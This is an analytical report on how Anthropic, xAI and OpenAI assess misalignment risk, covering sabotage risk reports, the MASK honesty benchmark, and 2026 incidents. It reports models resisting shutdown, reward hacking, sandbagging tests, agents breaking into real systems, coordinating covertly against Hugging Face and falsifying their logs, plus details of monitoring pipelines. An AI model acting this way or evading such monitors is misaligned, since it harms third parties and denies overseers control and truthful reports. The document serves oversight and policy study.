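For an internal model, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of reaching its finding. A Risk Report must also cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

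### The alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was testing for misalignment well before it had a rule about the results. Its May 2025 safety report on two new models, *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, was the first to include a detailed alignment assessment. The assessment covered deception, hidden goals, self-preservation, sandbagging, skill at subtle sabotage, flattery, and excessive obedience to harmful instructions. Anthropic ran automated audits of the models' behaviour, organised a company-wide testing exercise, and reviewed what the models did during reinforcement learning.

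A separate set of tests, covering weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous capabilities, determined which protections each model needed. Anthropic ran these tests on several versions of each model, including some without safety training, and compiled the scores from all of them. It released Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It named no alignment result that would have led to stricter protections.

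A fixed pass mark would have been hard to choose. Exame reports in *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) that Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive at a simulated company in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the rate does not predict how it behaves in everyday use. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that several later models never blackmailed anyone in the original test, but warned that they might have already learned about it. If Anthropic had made release depend on this test, it would have blocked Opus 4 because of an artificial scenario and might then have approved later models that passed only because they had learned the answer.

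### The pilot report's three claims

In October 2025 Anthropic combined this kind of evidence into a full argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. No rule required the report, because Opus 4 had not crossed the research threshold. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented it as practice for future obligations.

Anthropic (2025) assessed Opus 4's sabotage risk, meaning how likely the model was to contribute significantly to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. The term excludes cases where harmful human intent plays a central role. It also excludes lesser misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that only works on the tests. Anthropic made three general claims about the model, covering its reliability, ability to deceive and goals.

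The first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. The evidence came from the system card's autonomy tests and Anthropic's own experience. The model sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, called software functions that did not exist, and tried to receive payments at made-up account numbers. An agent that makes such errors would struggle to carry out a long secret plan.

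Anthropic considered whether the model might be sandbagging, or faking its incompetence, and thought this very unlikely. The company had trained it hard for reliability, which would have made sandbagging difficult. Seeming unreliable would also have been a poor strategy for a scheming model, since it made Anthropic less willing to use the model widely or give it access. Earlier models had similar weaknesses that had improved gradually, so real incompetence was a simpler explanation than the model suddenly becoming good at pretending.

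The second claim was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic used three tests to measure this:

- SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor catching it. All the models performed poorly enough to support the claim, and Opus 4 was easy to catch because it kept mentioning the side task in its written reasoning.
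- A research sandbagging test measures whether a model can deliberately do worse machine-learning research without detection. Opus 4 was about as good at this as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its attempts were generally either obvious often enough to be caught or too weak to spoil the work.
- A subversion strategy test measures how well a model can plan around inconsistent oversight. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use, though it was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work looked obviously different.

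These scores suggest that many kinds of sabotage would fail or be noticed. They also make the evidence about the model's goals more believable, since a model that can't hide a side task probably can't fool a long audit either. But Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and thought better prompting might improve the scores noticeably. It also disclosed that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which is a weakness because all three tests monitored that reasoning in some form.

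The third claim was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that remained stable across interactions. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated cases. It relied on the alignment audit, monitoring, and experience with the model after release. It also used "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to check whether their audits detect the misbehavior.

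Safeguards provided further support. Staff might notice odd behaviour while working, and Anthropic also had automated reviews of completed coding sessions, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. The company described these safeguards together as "incomplete but nontrivial".

The supports are not fully independent. The audit is good evidence about the model's goals only while the model is too weak to deceive the auditors, and the same is true of much of the monitoring. A more capable model would therefore weaken several parts of the argument at once. Anthropic acknowledged something similar when it wrote that losing any one support could increase the risk substantially.

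### Nine pathways to harm

General claims about a model don't show that every form of sabotage is unlikely, so Anthropic also assessed nine specific pathways:

| Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do slightly worse work across a large amount of safety research |
| Targeted research sabotage | Spoil particular safety projects |
| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses that a future misaligned model could use |
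| Data poisoning | Corrupt the material used to train later models |
| Leaks | Harm its developer by giving away proprietary information |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself outside the company and operate there |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without authorisation |
| Sabotage at other developers | Interfere with research at another well-funded AI company |
| Decision sabotage in government | Distort the decisions of a major government |

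For each pathway, Anthropic stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond, and factors specific to the case. The balance varies by pathway. For example, a model's limited reliability is strong evidence against a plan that needs weeks of flawless secrecy, but it offers much less protection against a single harmful act. Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, which it also considered the least direct route to catastrophe.

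This breakdown improves on an overall misalignment score, which would hide the difference between a model that might leak a document and one that might corrupt its successor's training. The breakdown also shows where a new safeguard would help most, but it covers only the pathways that somebody thought of.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It was reasonably confident in this overall assessment and moderately confident that Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals, but its staff could not agree on a precise probability. The assessment covered Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which already had system cards when the report came out. Those newer models had shown signs of evaluation awareness, which Anthropic took as a warning that future models might be able to subvert many of its assessments.

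### From three claims to eight

Anthropic changed its argument as its models improved. The pilot report started with the model's limited abilities. *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) started with what earlier models and training incentives would lead one to expect, then turned to the alignment assessment. It now cited the model's limited reliability as a reason to think the model could not undermine that assessment. *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026) added evidence about training, including reviews of the training environments and attempts to find holes in Anthropic's monitoring of reinforcement learning. It also assessed the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down and to keep secrets.

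The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes eight claims about misalignment. It covers the public model Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. The argument separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it might have missed. It further separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from the context-dependent kind, which would appear only in certain situations. In outline, the claims are:

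1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
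7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could occur.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

This list shows which cases worry Anthropic most. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against a pervasively misaligned model that has gone undetected, so it relies more on the claim that no such model exists.

Multiplying the chance of hidden misalignment by the chance that safeguards fail against it combines the third and sixth claims. With invented figures of 2 percent and 30 percent, the risk is 0.6 percent. But a model that has evaded its auditors is probably also good at evading its monitors, so the second figure has to be the failure rate for that kind of model. If that rate is 90 percent, the risk triples to 1.8 percent. Anthropic lists related limitations, including that models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise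 more evaluations, than it believes.

Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed mistakes that weakened its own case. The mistakes Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* include training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure, and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A test score would not have included these admissions, although they matter a great deal to how far anyone should trust the scores.

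### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot, when Anthropic gave it both the public and the unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In early 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of the Opus 4.6 report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match the later one (METR, 2026).

The reviewers have not always accepted Anthropic's reasoning. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had based its finding about what the models could do mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

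On 20 October, METR published its review of the August misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

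METR therefore agreed with the rating but rejected much of the support for it. This matters more for the next model than for the last one, because the risk might stay low as abilities grew if good alignment and strong monitoring were the reason it was low, but an argument based mainly on weak abilities would get weaker with each new generation. Anthropic had expected early arguments of this kind to rely on capability limits, but METR's finding suggests that the evidence needed to replace those limits was not ready.

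Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Version 3.4 describes a more independent process, in which reviewers may publish any concerns that do not reveal confidential information. Anthropic has to use that process only if its models cross the threshold for automated AI research and it has heavily redacted the public report, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

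### The 2026 incidents

On 30 July, two weeks before publishing the August report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

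In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour had been misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Its earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), called the two problems motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that previous system cards had described both.

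The incidents therefore do not show that Claude has a hidden long-term goal, and they only slightly weaken the claim about unknown pervasive misalignment. They weaken the claims about known misalignment more, because Anthropic had already seen both tendencies in testing and a single mistake in setting up a sandbox let them affect real organisations. The harm was still far from catastrophic, and the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

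Anthropic did less well at detecting incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. It found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February without knowing about the incident. A written argument can draw on many kinds of evidence, but only evidence the company has noticed. After finding the incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. It found no other case as severe, which is reassuring about the number of such break-ins, but the January incident had still gone unnoticed for seven months.

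Anthropic also looked for causes in training. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) reports that in April the company stopped changing its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Some allowed reward hacking, where a model uses a loophole to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, this model tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal systems and change its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparable behaviour. The experiment identifies one way that ordinary training could produce dangerous habits, though Anthropic does not consider it the only cause.

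Since then, the company has added a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they run. In October it disclosed further unauthorised actions on real websites. In one, Exame reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 was demonstrating how to use web pages when it sent police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The message was classed as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic then restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

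Anthropic first interpreted the break-ins more leniently than it did in its September assessment, telling Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this view, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration also can't explain a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. A rule written in advance, such as one counting any unauthorised access to a real system as a misalignment failure, would have left less room for the first interpretation.

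### Judgement and fixed lines

Anthropic's written assessments suit the available evidence because they can combine weak tests with incident records, training reviews and knowledge of the safeguards. With this method, a company also has to explain why a result matters. For example, before treating a model's poor sabotage scores as evidence that it lacks the ability, the company has to ask whether the model was really trying.

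The drawback is that Anthropic decides how to weigh everything. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final word on whether an assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The policy does not name a rating at which Anthropic must withhold a model. When the rating rose from "very low" to "low", outsiders could see the change but had no rule for what Anthropic should do in response. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, which means the policy's value depends on how much people trust the company.

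Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it would prefer third parties to judge whether an assessment's arguments are adequate. For now, outsiders can mostly check procedure, such as whether reports appear on time and whether Anthropic explains its redactions. The company has also committed to an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and to showing the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public versions were misleading.

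A numerical threshold would still require judgement. Anthropic's policy has one for automated research, which a company's models can cross by doubling the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). AI's own contribution to research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

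Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". The interval includes values above and below a doubling, and the cause of the increase is also uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the public version cannot settle the question themselves.

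## xAI's early threshold on an honesty benchmark

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, tried the kind of fixed line that Anthropic avoids. In August 2025 it wrote that it would accept a model for deployment only if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure. Six days later it reported a rate of 71.9 percent for a model that it released anyway. By the end of June 2026 it had dropped the number from its framework.

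### The limit and its justification

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework covering malicious use and loss of control, and promised an update within three months. It published the update, the *Risk Management Framework*, on 20 August. The *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) does not define loss of control, and calls exact scenarios speculative and hard to specify. It also notes that many scenarios, such as a superintelligent system escaping its developers, assume hacking skills that xAI already tested for under misuse. Beyond those skills, xAI considered tendencies that might make loss of control more likely. It named benchmarks for two of these, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users), but set a limit only for lying.

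xAI's limit was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", which it called a risk acceptance criterion for deployment. Under its stated policy, release depended on a measured propensity, which was not the case at OpenAI or Google at the time.

xAI gave no reason for choosing one half. In the same framework it allowed models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it did not explain that figure either. But the biology limit at least followed from a threat model, with a list of the steps in making a weapon where xAI wanted its models to withhold help. xAI offered no comparable account of how a model that lies on 55 percent of MASK questions would lead to a loss of control when one that lies on 45 percent would not. It also acknowledged that realistic evaluations are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a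 test.

In December xAI (2025) renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and presented it as complying with California's new law. It kept the MASK limit and repeated its plan to add others. The next version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, does define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but it neither mentions MASK nor gives any figure. xAI now says it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk and makes an overall judgement, but it does not list the tiers.

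### How MASK scores an answer

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, and its 1,000 questions are meant to separate lying from being wrong. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be advantageous and records its answer, then uses an independent scenario to find out what the model believes, and compares the answer with that belief.

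Here is an invented example. A system prompt makes the model a sales assistant for a tobacco company and tells it to protect sales. A customer asks whether smoking causes lung cancer. In separate conversations that don't mention the company, the tester asks the same question neutrally. The possible results include these:

| Answers to the neutral question | Answer to the customer | Score |
|---|---|---|
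| Always "yes" | "No" | Lie |
| Always "yes" | "Yes" | Not a lie |
| Always "yes" | "I can't discuss that" | Not a lie |
| Sometimes "yes", sometimes "no" | "No" | Not a lie, because the model has no consistent belief |

The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions, so a rate of 0.43 means about 430 lies per 1,000 questions. A model that dodges questions or has unstable beliefs can get a lower rate without telling the truth more often.

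### The reported rates

xAI has published these rates for successive models:

| Model | Reported | Dishonesty rate | Distance from the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | 7 points under |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 21.9 points over |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | 3 points under |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | 13 points over |
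| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | 1 point under |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | 4 points under |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified MASK | 23 points under |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, with new scoring | No published limit |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90%, with new scoring | No published limit |

xAI had already released Grok 4 when it published the limit. In July, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) had criticised the missing documentation. xAI gave the framework and Grok 4's passing score the same date.

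Grok Code Fast 1 was therefore the first test of the published rule. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention the limit. It suggests that safety training may be partly responsible for the high rate, because the training had taught the model to answer every question that did not clearly express a prohibited intent. It concludes that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", since the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant.

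*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the limit had no exception for coding models. Exempting them is also hard to defend, because a coding agent can run commands and change files, which gives it more opportunities for sabotage than a chatbot has.

Grok 4 Fast passed only when it reasoned before answering. Grok 4.1 passed with and without reasoning, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a score only one percentage point under the limit with reasoning. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of situations in which a model might lie, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. The score is therefore too close to the limit to show that the underlying rate of lying is below one half.

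The scores also seem to have had little influence on xAI's conclusions. The company wrote that Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast each presented "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". If the limit had separated acceptable models from unacceptable ones, xAI should have reached a different conclusion about a model at 71.9 percent than about one at 43 percent.

### From lying under pressure to sabotage

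Honesty is a reasonable thing to measure. A model that sabotages its developer's work will probably have to lie about it at some point. Overseers could learn a lot from questioning a model that never lied, but less from questioning one that readily contradicts what it believes.

But the pressure to lie in MASK comes from the prompt. A low rate of lying shows that a model resists other people's reasons for lying. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do for a goal of its own. A model sabotaging its work could tell the truth throughout MASK and lie only about the sabotage. AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

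Palisade Research's shutdown tests support this objection. Grok 4 met the MASK limit but resisted shutdown in most of the runs. Its MASK score didn't predict this, since a model can disable a shutdown script openly, without lying to anyone.

For sabotage, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) allows a rough comparison. xAI ran automated audits in which a model could act against its user or against xAI:

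| Model | Lying on MASK | Acted against the user | Acted against xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 23% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 | 46–49% | 22% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 14% | 4% |

Lying rose slightly from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 while sabotage barely changed, and both fell in Grok 4.20. Three models are too few to establish a link between the two, and xAI penalised harmful tendencies in general when it trained Grok 4.20, which could have lowered each rate separately. The audits also tested an unusual kind of sabotage, in which the model acts unprompted against an operator with highly unethical aims, such as deliberately flooding a village. A model that intervenes in such a case may have good values but poor respect for human control, and a test of lying can't distinguish that from a harmful goal.

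xAI later measured a kind of honesty that matters more for agents. Its internal FalseClaimBench checks whether a coding agent reports work that it never did, by comparing the agent's claims with the final state of the files. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a score of 84 percent fully true reports, which was better than the two competing models it tested. Yet this model had a dishonesty rate of only 0.67 percent on the revised MASK. Some of the untrue reports may have been honest mistakes, but an operator who relied on the MASK figure would have trusted the agent's account of its own work too much.

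### Improving the score

A developer can lower a MASK score without making its model safer in general. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user cut the model's dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 percent without it. As in the shutdown experiments, the score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The instruction is a useful safeguard while it is in the prompt, but xAI said its deployed system prompt did not include one. It recommended that outside developers add the instruction for applications where truthfulness matters most.

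xAI thought better instruction-following might explain why Grok 4.20 was more honest than Grok 4. The same improvement made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse, and its rate of cooperating with misuse under them rose from 16 to 32 percent. MASK overrides system prompts, so it interferes with each agent's instructions in the version where several agents work together. xAI therefore reported no MASK result for that version, although the result was supposed to govern its release.

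There is no evidence that xAI trained its models on the MASK questions themselves. But the questions are public, and xAI trains models in environments designed to draw out behaviour it wants to discourage. If those environments closely resemble the test, the score will improve more than the model's honesty elsewhere.

The largest drop, from 27 percent to under 1 percent, came with a change in scoring. In July 2026 xAI introduced MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible, because an actor who denies that smoking is harmful is not lying. But xAI gave no score under the old method for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop reflects greater honesty. If most of the drop comes from the scoring, the original limit mainly restricted role-play.

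The rate in the new series has already risen. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 1.90 percent, nearly three times the figure for Grok 4.5. Both rates are low, and xAI has not published a limit that would show how large an increase would matter.

### A checkable number and a weak proxy

The best defence of xAI's limit is that anyone could check it. Within weeks, outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it, without access to xAI's internal evidence. They could not have checked Google's stealth tests in the same way, because Google had not said what score would reach its threshold. A developer can also improve a public limit over time. xAI described its benchmarks as examples, said it might revise the list, and eventually corrected a flaw in MASK.

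But outside scrutiny changed little. AI Lab Watch wrote that xAI had not replied to its criticism. The extra thresholds that xAI promised in August 2025 were still only planned in December, and the June 2026 framework contains none. For Grok 4.5, xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, wrote that it tracked the MASK rate "as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Forkast reported that the company had shipped the model without a model card. The card is dated 14 July, six days after the first users got access, so those users could not check the indicator before the release.

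The weak proxy also gave false assurance, because Grok 4.1 could pass xAI's only numerical test for loss of control while lying on nearly half the questions. xAI set no limit for sabotage or shutdown resistance. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion would probably have kept MASK out of its tracked categories, since MASK results don't correlate closely with the potential for severe harm. OpenAI therefore avoided setting a meaningless threshold, but it also gave outsiders no threshold to hold it to.

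Legislators could repeat xAI's mistake on a larger scale. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that a proposal for governing frontier AI relied on metrics for loss of control that do not yet exist and summarized several years of work in single sentences. A law that required a number too soon would encourage companies to choose whichever benchmark was available and easy to pass.

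xAI lost little by measuring honesty early, and the published rates are what made its inconsistencies visible. The damage came from treating a score below the limit as grounds for acceptance without a threat model to support it, and then ignoring a score above it. An immature test is better suited to raising an alarm than to clearing a model for release. Had xAI used MASK that way, the 71.9 percent result would have obliged it to look for false claims in real coding work before releasing Grok Code Fast 1. It reported a test of that kind nearly a year later, with FalseClaimBench.

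## The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's new conditions for training and release

xAI published a limit for lying and then released a model that exceeded it. In September 2026 OpenAI did nearly the reverse, withholding a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in alignment tests for which it had published no limit. By then OpenAI had spent two months tightening its rules, after models it was testing broke into another company's computers.

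### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, without many of its usual safeguards in order to measure the models' full ability. Each model ran as many agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service for installing software, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

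METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The damage was far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm.

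Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to act. It wrote in its technical report on the incident that agents in a training run had started leaving each other notes in May, and that an internal team saw some of this behavior, as well as forbidden internet access, later that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not understand how significant the message board was.

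### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI identified four tendencies behind the breach: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join in.

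Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common. Some of these actions had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat them.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more emphasis on the search for solutions.

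METR's explanation is more worrying because it means the agents were trying to deceive the system that judged them. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI responded in its own report that none of the attempts it had seen altered the logs its graders and monitors use, and that it had found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

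*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accuses OpenAI of treating the problem as mostly ordinary. OpenAI has good grounds for an ordinary explanation, because there is no evidence that the agents shared a hidden long-term goal. But an ordinary motive was enough to lead hundreds of agents to work together against a real company.

### Evidence that the experiments lacked

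Palisade's shutdown tests left open whether models were confused by their instructions, and nobody was harmed when a model kept working. In the July breach, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it anyway, while others recognised the same thing and refused. The breach also showed how a misaligned tendency could lead to harm outside the company, the kind of threat model that OpenAI had found immature in 2025.

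OpenAI called the breach an outlier that depended on impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents, so it did not provide a reliable rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI then built a test of how often models attack the systems around them during ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's surrounding software and standing instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Testing the ChatGPT version could therefore have made the model look far safer than the version running inside OpenAI.

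Many of OpenAI's changes concern training and internal testing, because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the research model.

### The pauses of August

After discovering the breach, OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also quarantined the research model's weights, then gradually resumed work under tighter controls.

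On 7 August, OpenAI announced a separate concern about Astra, a model that it was preparing for release and that had played no part in the breach. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

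The 2025 framework already had rules for developing a model with Critical cyber capability, but no equivalent rule for a model that had merely shown it would misbehave.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but its announcement did not name an alignment result as the deciding factor.

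The company also expanded its monitoring, which works in stages:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators review the model's reasoning and actions.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

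OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, the requirement covered all tool use. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a workload needs 1,000 chips to run a model, monitoring would need about 200 more. That is a sixth of the combined total, rather than the fifth of the machine that Constantin described, and the estimate does not cover OpenAI's other computing.

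OpenAI replayed the July breach with its expanded monitoring. The system alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had entered Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from the breach, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

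### Evidence of alignment during training

OpenAI announced in August that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". According to its technical report, this includes sorting misaligned behaviour by severity during reinforcement learning and setting thresholds for the company's response. Depending on the severity, OpenAI will contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next run.

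The company also said it would run alignment tests on models it never releases, including those it uses to teach other models. It would define which behaviours staff must escalate, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve resuming it. These rules address the failure in June, when staff saw the misbehaviour but let the test continue. OpenAI gave no figures for the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much misbehaviour would stop a run.

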